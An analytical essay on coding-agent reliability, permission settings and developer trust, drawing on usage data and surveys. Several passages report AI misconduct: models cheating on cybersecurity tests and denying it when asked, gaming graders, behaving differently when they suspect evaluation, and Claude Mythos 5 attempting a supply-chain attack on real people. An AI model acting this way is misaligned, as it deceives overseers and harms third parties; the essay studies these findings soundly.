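If people gave more freedom to more reliable agents, the models at the top of the table should have the most unattended use. The available data aren't enough to check this, because Gray Swan publishes cheating rates but no usage figures, and vendors' user totals mix people who chat with people who run agents. A test would need the number of unattended runs for each model, preferably with prices and default settings, since a cheap model may be popular even if it cheats.

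The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind Codex and Claude Code, which does fit the reliability explanation. But those products spread long before the tracker existed, so their users can't have been following it. The two companies' models also lead Epoch's general capability index, and people may well have chosen them for their capability.

### What a hundred clean runs prove

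Most users will never consult a tracker and will judge an agent by their own experience with it. Suppose an agent fails with probability q on each run, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. After 100 runs without a failure, the user can be fairly sure that the agent fails less than 3% of the time.

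Thirty clean runs are enough for an everyday job like the $200 one, because they put the failure rate below its break-even rate of 10%. The $10,000 job has a break-even rate of 0.2% and would need 1,500 clean runs, which would take a developer who carefully checks five runs a week almost six years.

An agent with 100 clean runs may fail far less often than the 3% upper bound, but the user can't tell. An agent that fails once in a hundred runs has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, and one that fails once in a thousand has a 90% chance. Many users of the worse agent will therefore see the same clean record as most users of the better one, although their expected losses are ten times as high.

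Independence is a strong assumption as well. If an agent tends to succeed or fail on whole kinds of task, as GPT-5 often did in METR's tests, the hundredth run of a familiar job adds little. Imagine that the 100 runs consist of ten kinds of job, and that the agent either handles a kind perfectly or always fails at it. The user then has ten independent observations, and up to about 26% of new kinds of job could still fail. (The 3/n rule gives 30%, which is a little high for such a small n.)

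Hidden failures weaken the inference more. If a user notices only a share d of failures, n apparently clean runs bound the total failure rate at 3/(dn). So 100 such runs rule out failure rates above 6% if d is one half, but only those above 12% if d is one quarter. If the user would never notice a certain kind of failure, no number of apparently clean runs can bound how often it happens.

Users can't fully rely on automatic tests to judge an agent's reliability, because the agent may cheat on them. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises and audited every attempt. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Telling the models not to cheat, with explicit consequences and a list of forbidden methods, cut cheating from 33.0% of attempts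 to 8.5%, though eight models still cheated and passed.

Users can't rely on asking the agent afterwards either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when questioned. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that searched the transcripts may have missed some cases. In both studies the models were solving hacking exercises, where stealing the answer is an obvious shortcut, so the rates probably don't carry over to database migrations. The difficulty of spotting a false success may carry over better, since US government evaluators at CAISI also needed an AI tool to search their logs for agents that had used leaked solutions or gamed the grader.

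When the vendor releases a new model, the user has to start the count again. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Five checked runs a week over that period come to about 55, enough to bring the bound down to 5.5%. New versions are often better, as users may reasonably expect. Gray Swan's cheating rate, for example, fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. But some of the agent abilities that Rabanser and colleagues measured got worse between generations, and users can't tell from their own records which ones will get worse next. Rabanser and colleagues also point out that even without a new model, an agent's performance can silently degrade when databases, data formats and tools change around it.

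Users could learn much more by pooling their results. A thousand people with 100 checked runs each would have 100,000 runs, enough to estimate the rates of quite rare failures. Public collections of incidents don't allow such estimates because nobody knows how many runs went without incident. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, and an AI classifier rated 121 of them severe. Those 121 could have come from a hundred thousand runs or from ten billion. Vendors know how many runs there were, but their telemetry is private, and it can't record a failure that neither the software nor the user detected.

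### When the model suspects a test

Users depend largely on tests by vendors, research groups and government institutes to learn about rare and severe failures. A test is less informative if the agent behaves differently in it than it would at work, and current models often detect signs that they are being tested.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering this doesn't necessarily change what a model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own audit, which looked for cases where it did by reading the model's internal activity. The readings linked awareness of a test to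 a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about the size of the effect, or even whether it makes the model behave better or worse.

The 3/n rule shows roughly how much evidence could be lost this way. Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without a failure but suspects a test in 960 of them. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, its failure rate is below 0.3%. If it is always on its best behaviour when it suspects a test, only the other 40 runs are evidence about ordinary work, and the limit rises to 7.5%. A user has no practical way to check which assumption is correct.

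An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) against real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real. An agent that mistakes a live system for a test could do the same damage at work, and in an unattended run nobody would be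 there to correct it.

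## Who lets agents run without approval, according to usage data?

Users have little solid evidence of how often their agents fail badly, but every session starts with some permission setting. Coding products record these settings, and much of the public information about them comes from Anthropic, which sells the agent it measures and has a commercial interest in people using it more freely.

### What Anthropic counted

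Anthropic's February 2026 study used two sources of data from late 2025 and early 2026. The first was whole Claude Code sessions, which showed approval settings, interruptions and the length of each run (Anthropic calls a run a "turn"). The second was a random sample of 998,481 single actions from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Anthropic could not join these actions into sessions. For privacy reasons, its researchers could not read the underlying conversations, so Claude classified them by complexity, success, risk and human involvement.

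| Measure | Whom it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions on full auto-approve | Claude Code users who joined after 19 September 2025 | About 20% for people with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | Claude Code users, by experience | 5% at around 10 sessions, about 9% among experienced users |
| Median turn | All interactive Claude Code use | About 45 seconds, varying between 40 and 55 |
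| Longest one in a thousand turns | All interactive Claude Code use | Under 25 minutes in late September, over 45 in early January, then a slight decline |
| Human interventions per session | Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 in August, 3.3 in December |
| Actions with some human involvement | Public API | 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on highly complex ones |

### Who reaches 750 sessions

Anthropic thinks the gradual doubling of the auto-approve rate suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but the rate could rise the same way if nobody ever changed a setting. Suppose 1,000 people sign up, of whom 200 always auto-approve and 800 never do. If 60% of the first group and 22.5% of the second last until their 750th session, 120 auto-approvers and 180 others remain. The rate has risen from 20% to 40% only because a larger share of the people who never auto-approve left.

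Some selection of this kind is almost certain. Anthropic published the study 152 days after the earliest of these users could have signed up, so reaching 750 sessions took an average of about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been keen from the start, or may do work that suits an unattended agent. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much of the rise comes from people changing their habits.

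A better model could also explain part of the rise with experience, in which case the curve would partly reflect reliability. Hardly anyone in this group could have had 750 sessions by October, so the most experienced users were mostly working later in the period, when they could choose Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November. Beginners' sessions are spread across the whole period.

Anthropic accepts that some of the rise may also come from people changing the product's default of manual approval to suit their preferences. To turn off every check, users had to find a start-up option with "dangerously" in its name, so some who would have used it from the first day may not have learned about it until many sessions later.

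Still, some people seem to loosen the settings over time. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the Brazilian company Zup built for its own developers. It reports that developers started in approval mode and moved to autonomous mode at their own pace as they grew more confident. The account comes from the team that built the agent and includes no counts, but the change is in the same direction as in Anthropic's figures.

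Experienced users may also have different tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, suggests how much this could matter. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. A novice's prompt set off about five actions and an expert's about twelve, or 140% more. After the researchers adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale added only 9%. That comes to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert, so the adjustment removes most of the raw gap.

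Expertise at a task is different from time spent with the product. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, even after 750 sessions. But if the same adjustment shrank the auto-approve curve by a similar amount, the effect of experience itself would be much smaller than a doubling.

### What interruptions reveal

Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee their agents, because they interrupt them more often as they require approval less often. This is plausible, and the rise in interruptions is decent evidence that some users are watching.

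The higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users catch as much as before. Someone in manual mode can stop a bad command by refusing the prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption. For example, a beginner might refuse something in 6% of turns and interrupt another 5%. If the same person later auto-approves everything and interrupts 9% of turns, their interruption rate has nearly doubled, but the share of turns they correct has fallen from 11% to 9%. The interruption and auto-approval curves are also separate averages, so the people who interrupt may not be the ones who auto-approve.

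Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than to correct them. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. About 91% of experienced users' turns had no interruptions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says of the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

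Claude stopped on its own more often than people stopped it, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Most of these stops had little to do with danger. Claude offered a choice between approaches in 35% of them and sought approval before acting in 11%. But the stops gave users a chance to look at the work, whatever the approval setting.

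### Longer runs and bigger tasks

The longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in length in about three months, with no sharp jumps when new models launched. Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the only cause. It suggests that heavy users were also building trust and attempting more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving.

There were few launches to test this on. Anthropic's *Release notes* list two new models between mid-October and early January, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much larger Opus 4.5. Anthropic plotted a seven-day rolling average, which would make an overnight jump after Opus 4.5 look like a week-long climb.

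The decline after mid-January fits neither growing trust nor growing capability. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, yet the longest turns were still below their peak when Anthropic published on the 18th. Anthropic's main suggested explanation is that the number of users doubled in those weeks. If newcomers doubled the number of turns but produced no long ones, the cutoff for the longest one in a thousand turns would fall to the old cutoff for the longest one in five hundred, even if existing users worked exactly as before. Anthropic also suspects that people returned from the holidays to work that was more tightly defined than their hobby projects.

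Data from outside Anthropic show a bigger effect of new models, but this result is not very trustworthy. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code telemetry with GitHub records from companies that use Jellyfish's software. The median run lasts one minute, close to Anthropic's figure, and one in a thousand lasts at least 94 minutes. The longest runs stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes with Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.7, they rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90. The first people to try a new model may well give it their biggest jobs, which would produce such a spike. The chart also shows Opus 4.7 in use from mid-March, a month before Anthropic released it, so at least some of the labels or dates must be doubtful.

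Jellyfish looked at a few of its longest runs individually. One agent had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish. Another was checking something every ten minutes and producing nothing. A person gives up very little control in such runs, however long they last. Jellyfish also found low human involvement in 83% of the longest turns, but this is partly because it defines a turn as ending when the user gives any input.

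In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, OpenAI measured the size of tasks rather than the length of runs. A classifier estimated how long each request to Codex would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The sample was one in a thousand individual accounts, limited to people who let OpenAI train on their data.

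Counting everyone who makes at least one such request exaggerates the change if people also send more prompts. If one prompt in 500 is that large, someone who sends ten prompts a month has a 2% chance of including one, and someone who sends 150 has a 26% chance. Usage per person probably didn't grow fifteenfold, but any growth raises the share of people counted.

OpenAI says users moved to harder tasks as Codex became better at long independent work. That interpretation is closer to the reliability explanation than Anthropic's is. During the period both companies observed, the models improved while users gained practice, and usage totals alone can't separate the two effects. Users also make their biggest requests at the start of a conversation and then send smaller follow-ups, so many evidently come back to see what the agent did, and a large request doesn't necessarily mean an unattended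 run.

### Whether freedom goes to agents that succeed

From August to December, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell by 39%. This is what we would expect if unattended use follows reliability. None of the study's other figures compares autonomy with results in this way.

The success rate and the number of interventions match less closely than they appear to, because the success rate covers only the hardest of four task categories, while the number of interventions is an average over all sessions. Claude also judged whether the tasks succeeded. Staff learning to write better instructions would produce both trends even if the model hadn't changed.

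The study of expertise also offers some support. After adjusting for the type of work, 15% of novices' sessions ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. The same agent is therefore more reliable with some users than with others, and practised users may have good reason to give it more freedom. But success nearly levelled off after the intermediate level, while the agent's freedom, measured by actions per prompt, kept rising at every step up to expert.

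The API figures suggest that unattended use doesn't follow reliability. People were less involved in complex tasks, even though agents fail more often on longer and harder ones. Anthropic gives two likely reasons. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, although Anthropic can't see how experienced its API customers' users are.

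The first reason is that the effort of checking, as in the break-even calculation, can outweigh a higher failure rate. There may also be simpler explanations. Anthropic counted single actions, so a person who steers an agent five times shows up in a larger share of a ten-action task than of a thousand-action one. Its examples of complex work also include autonomous searches for unknown security holes, and it suspects that many of the riskiest actions in the sample were tests, such as simulated attacks, which don't need close supervision.

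Potential harm seems to matter more than difficulty. Claude scored actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Routine checks on the health of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A sensible user would also allow roughly this much more autonomy for low-risk actions, because at any given failure rate, checking is less worthwhile when a failure would do less harm.

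These examples come from the extremes, however, and a low autonomy score may mean only that someone asked for one particular record. Claude judged 0.8% of the actions in the sample, or about 8,000, to be irreversible.

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares METR's 50% time horizon for Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with its longest turns, which last roughly 42 minutes, but acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable. Even for the $200 job, it makes sense to stop checking only when the chance of success is above 50%, so people who leave agents alone for less time than that horizon may be judging them quite well.

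### The settings people had chosen by June 2026

In August Anthropic published a second set of figures in an article explaining why it was about to change Claude Code's default. As of June, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass permissions mode, which has almost no checks. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

The 62% covers behaviour as minor as clicking "don't ask again" for the command that runs the tests, and it counts anyone who tried bypass mode once the same as someone who uses it constantly. The 25% is much firmer evidence, because it counts sessions that began with the checks off. It doesn't show that auto-approval had fallen since February, when the rate among experienced users was over 40%, because the February figure measured full auto-approve by experience and the June figure measures the starting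 mode across all users. By June people could also use auto mode, which may have attracted some who would otherwise have bypassed all checks.

Even more users had written allow-rules, which let some shell commands run without approval. Of active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had one, and the share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any script in a language such as Python. Rules that permit almost anything therefore belong to nearly everyone with a rule if those are shares of all active users, or to about 24% of active users if they are shares of the people with rules. Either way, many sessions that look manual involve very little manual approval.

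Anthropic's explanations for why users bypass approval have little to do with reliability. In its engineering account of auto mode, Anthropic describes the bypass option as a way to avoid approval fatigue. *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the old default made it impossible to start a large task and walk away. Users could want to avoid irritating prompts or let a task run uninterrupted without believing that the agent had become safer.

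### The default changes

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, people had to turn it on. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). Users who had never saved a preference saw a notice, and those who had chosen another mode might be asked once whether they wanted to switch.

Most approval prompts stopped for users who had been answering them, although neither the model nor users' experience with the agent had changed overnight. The increase in unattended use that took months to appear in the February curve could now happen in one session, even a beginner's first.

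Not everyone gained autonomy. People who had saved bypass mode as their default and accepted the offer to switch would have more checks than before, because a classifier would now review actions that nothing had reviewed. The same is true of people with a very broad allow-rule, which auto mode suspends. The change therefore moved people towards the same setting from both looser and stricter ones, and a single total for "autonomy" would hide that.

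In one of Anthropic's safety tests for the change, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Anthropic also cited usefulness as a reason to remove the prompts, noting that Team and Enterprise customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). Those customers had chosen auto mode themselves, so they may have been more productive anyway.

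The product now also steers people towards auto mode in smaller ways. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a prompt for a shell command can include an option to approve it and switch to auto mode for the rest of the session. After a user reviews a plan, the first option offered is usually to continue in auto mode. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. In February, Anthropic had called stops initiated by the agent an important kind of oversight, so auto mode reduces both approval prompts and some of the questions that serve as a second check.

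By late November, interactive terminal sessions started in auto mode on every plan and cloud provider, with a few exceptions. Sessions at organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules still start in manual mode. Automated runs launched from a script also start in manual mode, with nobody present to approve actions, and the software refuses any action that needs approval.

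On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps from the following week. In September it had begun letting people hand over a larger task from any conversation without choosing a special mode. Someone who opens Claude to ask a question can therefore end up delegating a job and having a classifier approve the individual steps. Many of these people are not developers, have no test suite to run afterwards, and may never have decided how much freedom an agent should have.

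Weekly counts of sessions in each mode would show how many people kept the new default. Anthropic released Opus 5 three weeks before the switch and stopped charging for the classifier's work one week before it, so either change could also have affected the counts.

Employers also make this decision for their staff. Garner Health set auto mode as the default for all 550 of its employees. Auto mode is also the default at Anthropic, where staff told an audience in the summer that almost everyone uses it. That could reflect well-informed confidence in auto mode, or the fact that their employer chose the setting.

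### The same agents in different companies

OpenAI made a similar change to Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that users previously had to choose between frequent approvals and Full Access, which removes both the interruptions and the oversight. Auto-review gave them a reviewer agent instead. Auto-review sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than manual sessions. A model's reliability could not plausibly improve enough in a few months to make a careful user 200 times less inclined to check.

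Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends a similar setting to most users of the company's coding tool. Cursor reports that only a small share of actions reach the classifier, which blocks about 4% of them. These figures don't measure how many people have chosen the setting. All three companies now offer a setting that replaces some approval prompts with an automatic check.

OpenAI's employees are much more likely than its customers to run several Codex tasks at once. In one week of June, 67.4% of organisational users and 63.9% of individual users never ran two tasks at once. Among OpenAI's staff, only 10.7% never did, and 28.6% ran five or more at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* argues that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, usage would be similar wherever the same model is available. It attributes the difference to access to files and systems, management expectations, skills and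 review processes.

That argument is about adoption, and someone running five agents may still be checking them. The same model may also fail less often at OpenAI, where colleagues share instructions and know its weaknesses. The staff also have no usage limits, so an extra run requires almost nothing from them except attention.

OpenAI's less technical departments took up Codex quickly, which also suggests that more than reliability was involved. In functions such as legal and recruiting, Codex produced about 20% of AI output in early April, and ChatGPT produced the rest. Within a month, Codex's share had reached roughly 75%. This happened during a company-wide effort to get people to use Codex, with training sessions and regular feedback. So many people are unlikely to have seen enough of its failures in a month to explain the change.

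Evidence from consumer agents is less direct. *The Shift to Agentic AI* cites two studies of products from the search company Perplexity. One found that people used its browser agent for shopping, travel and media as well as work. The other matched similar tasks across two products and found that the more autonomous one did substantially more on the user's behalf and widened the range of tasks people attempted. The amount of work people delegate thus depends partly on which product they use. But delegating more work doesn't necessarily mean approving fewer steps. A shopper may let an agent fill a basket and still want to approve the payment.

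## What do developers say about trust, usefulness and autonomy?

Usage data show how much freedom people gave an agent, but not whether they trusted it. Researchers can ask about trust in surveys. The largest surveys come from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and people often cite them as proof that developers rely on AI tools they don't trust.

### Use and trust in the Stack Overflow surveys

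In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 84% of respondents used AI tools in their development work or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. Only 33% trusted the accuracy of the output, and 46% distrusted it. A year earlier 43% had trusted it, according to LeadDev's *Trust in AI coding tools is plummeting* (2025).

About 78% of respondents used AI tools, not counting those who only planned to, so at least 45% must have used tools whose accuracy they didn't say they trusted. Some 60% had a favourable view of using AI tools, so at least 27% were favourable without saying they trusted the tools' accuracy. We would expect this if people adopt tools because they are useful. But the figures cover chatbots and autocomplete as well as agents, and only 31% of respondents used agents at all in 2025.

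Most of the apparent rise in developers' trust in AI between 2025 and 2026 could come from new answer options in the survey. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (October 2026), with 30,903 responses, reports that 87% had some level of trust in AI output, compared with 31% the year before. (The 2025 results page gives 33%.) The 2025 survey offered degrees of trust and distrust, while the 2026 survey offered conditions.

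| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or no use of AI tools | 0.5% |

A developer who checks everything might have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and the first answer in 2026 without changing their mind. The question about attitudes changed much less, and the favourable share rose only from 60% to 62%, although more of those people were very favourable. The most popular answer in 2026 also gives little support for letting agents work unattended, since it makes trust depend on checking.

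The usage figures aren't comparable either. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow used to ask about AI tools in the "development process" and now asks about AI tools or agents in the respondent's "role at work". The 2026 survey also dropped the question that identified professional developers. Respondents (nearly 50,000 in 2025) volunteer, mostly through Stack Overflow's own channels, so the two surveys may have reached rather different people.

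A smaller survey in April 2026, with 1,100 responses, asked specifically about agents. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents used agents at work, up from 31% in 2025, and that daily use rose from 14% to 37%. Concern about agents' accuracy changed much less, falling from 87% to 82% (the later figure is from Salivio, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, 2026), though the share who felt strongly about it fell by ten points. Software architects were among the heaviest users, with 52% using agents daily, and also among the groups most sensitive to accuracy and security.

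The answer choices for people who don't use agents changed between the two surveys, so the figures can't show what happened to the 38% who had no plans to use agents in 2025. The April chart appears to put this group next to the 16% who now use some other kind of AI, but the two groups gave different answers.

In an April survey, 63% of developers said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that a quarter of Claude Code sessions in June started with almost no checks, because heavy users each count once in a survey but account for more of the sessions.

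### Why distrustful users may still be following reliability

Most of the figures in these surveys concern use, whereas the reliability explanation is about when people stop supervising agents. The surveys therefore don't show that reliability has little to do with the spread of agents.

For the $200 job in the break-even model, if a success is worth $60, a supervised agent is worth using up to a failure rate of 31%. Checking its work is worthwhile if it fails in more than 10% of runs. A developer who thinks the agent fails 20% of the time should therefore use it, distrust it and check its work. If agents improved from a 35% failure rate to 20%, use could spread quickly while everyone still had good reason to supervise them.

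People may also trust an agent with some tasks and not others. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew well, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. A developer might let an agent write tests unattended but keep it away from the live product, and still report distrust when answering a single question about all tasks.

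A survey could find widespread use and low trust even if every developer matched their supervision to how reliable they thought their agents were. This would happen if, for example, 30 in 100 developers trusted their agents and left them alone, while the other 70 distrusted theirs and checked every action. To rule this out, researchers need to ask the same people about both their worries and how they supervise their agents.

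### Autonomy depends more on the developer than on the activity

Wu and colleagues did something close to this in August and September 2026, when they surveyed 203 current users of coding agents. They recruited respondents through social media posts, referrals and Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. They screened out about 65% of submissions, many because people had answered implausibly fast.

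Respondents most often gave agents high autonomy (4 or 5 on a five-point scale) for testing (53%) and least often for planning (34%), but their answers varied widely within each activity. For example, 12% kept the agent under close supervision for testing, while 13% let it work independently on planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in autonomy (95% CI 22.7% to 32.7%), compared with 2.1% for average differences between activities (95% CI 0.4% to 4.8%).

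If developers agreed about what agents do well and granted autonomy accordingly, the type of activity should explain much more than 2.1%. The low figure is a problem for a simple version of the reliability explanation. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more in practice than the stakes. They also note that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project, which makes it awkward to allow more freedom for one activity than for another.

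Developers could still be granting autonomy according to reliability in ways the averages hide, because 70.3% of the variance remains unexplained. A developer whose project has excellent tests might grant a 5 for testing and a 2 for planning, while another with poor tests does the reverse. Both would be following reliability, but their answers would cancel out in the averages for each activity, leaving the pattern in the unexplained variance along with measurement error. Some of the differences between developers may also reflect reliability, since the same agent succeeds more often for people who know the task well. Others may come from how people use a five-point scale.

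Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who grant more autonomy make up for it with other protections, such as restricted access. They tested 110 pairings of an activity with a safeguard, and autonomy had no significant association with using the safeguard in any of them. More autonomy was associated with approving actions without close review in 48 of 77 pairings of an activity with a type of action. However, the survey had no question about allow-rules, and small effects are easy to miss in a sample of 203.

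Higher stakes did not seem to make developers more careful. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. They may have kept their agents away from live systems, where a careless approval could do the most harm.

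In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) found more variation between types of work. They asked 448 Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. They sorted 1,535 answers into five levels of autonomy. At the third level, the AI does the work but nothing takes effect until the developer approves it. At the fourth, the AI decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it.

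Most developers in the study by Choudhuri and colleagues accepted AI that produces work under their oversight. They accepted less autonomy for design, for work with people, and for work central to their professional identity. This partly conflicts with the 2.1% reported by Wu and colleagues, but Choudhuri and colleagues covered a wider range of work, including mentoring, and asked what developers would accept, while Wu and colleagues asked what they actually allow. Developers may say they would accept different levels of autonomy for different kinds of work but still use one setting for everything.

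Developers who felt accountable for a task were less likely to let AI act on their behalf. Those who found a task mentally demanding were more willing to let it make decisions. The second result fits the usefulness explanation, because handing over demanding work saves the most effort, and agents are not obviously most dependable at such work. But the study examined whether developers think AI should do a task and deliberately set aside whether it can, so it cannot show how much reliability matters compared with usefulness.

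### Developers who know about incidents

Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as generated code with passwords or keys written into it. Of these 147 people, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. If people adjusted their supervision to reliability, we would expect those who had heard about failures to be more careful.

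The odds were therefore about three times as high in the better-informed group. Adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how the researchers had recruited them, lowered the odds ratio only slightly, to 2.76 (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78).

This does not show that learning about incidents makes people careless. The survey was a single snapshot, so the approval habits may have come first, and people who approve actions with little checking may be more likely to have an incident of their own to report. Developers with heavy workloads might see more incidents and have less time to read prompts, and the analysis did not adjust for workload. People who tend to tick many boxes would also score higher on both questions.

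The informed group may even have started reviewing actions more closely. If 90% of them used to approve actions without close review, a fall to 70% would be a large improvement, but they would still look worse than the others. To find out, we would need to follow the same people before and after an incident. The result does cast doubt on the hope that awareness is enough, because most people who knew about the problems still often approved actions without close review.

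Most developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues were very concerned about leaks, excessive permissions and unsafe commands, but in 80 comparisons the researchers found no significant link between concern and the use of safeguards. Concerned developers did follow some privacy practices more often, such as removing sensitive details before prompting an agent.

### What would make developers grant more autonomy

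When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy, 66% of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability, such as getting the work right or understanding the project. 59% mentioned at least one of three other things: seeing what the agent does and why (35%), limits on what it can do (34%), and the ability to undo mistakes (19%). At least a quarter of the answers must have mentioned both reliability and one of these.

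The reliability explanation fits this evidence, since limits and rollback reduce the damage from failures. Other Microsoft developers asked for similar controls in the survey behind *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026). In it, 860 developers described AI systems they wanted for their work, and their recurring conditions included explicit limits on authority and access only to what the task requires.

But what people say would persuade them may differ from what did persuade them. Hardly anyone would name a tighter deadline or a new default setting, even if that was why they last stopped reading prompts. The wording of the question also affected the answers. Among 90 developers who answered both questions, 32% mentioned limits when asked about autonomy, but only 12% when asked for the one thing they would fix or add. Reliability came up about equally often (64% and 61%), which suggests that developers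 want it whether or not they are thinking about supervision.

### How people decide on a single request

Salerno and colleagues asked about individual permission requests, first in 18 interviews and then in a survey of 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the permission questions. Their answers depended heavily on risk. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, 77% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56% said they would never grant an agent full administrator access.

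Two thirds of the developers were also less likely to approve a request that didn't match what they had asked for, and 64% checked unexpected requests more carefully. This is a sensible use of limited attention, since a request unrelated to the task may mean the agent has misunderstood it.

The effect of familiarity is harder to interpret. About 32% of respondents said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times, as we would expect if unattended use follows reliability. About 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, which seems more like habit. Respondents could choose both answers, and they may not know which applies to them. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after the agent kept asking for similar ones.

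Even the people who cite good performance may have very little evidence of it. After five runs in a row without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

Time pressure separates the explanations better, because a deadline doesn't make an agent more reliable. An interviewee with three hours to deliver something described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of being faster. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. In the break-even model, a deadline makes the time a check takes matter more, so people may stop checking an agent even if they don't trust it more.

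These answers conflict somewhat with those that Wu and colleagues collected. In the Salerno survey, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, while in Wu and colleagues' survey, 21% often approved requests to read secrets or other sensitive files without close review. Both figures may be accurate, since the samples contain different people, but it is also easier to state a firm rule in a survey than to apply it after dozens of prompts in a day. Fewer people often approved access to secrets without close review than any other type of action, compared with 36% for access to the internet and connected tools. People do seem to consider risk when they approve requests, but less strictly than their stated rules suggest.

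### Felt and measured usefulness

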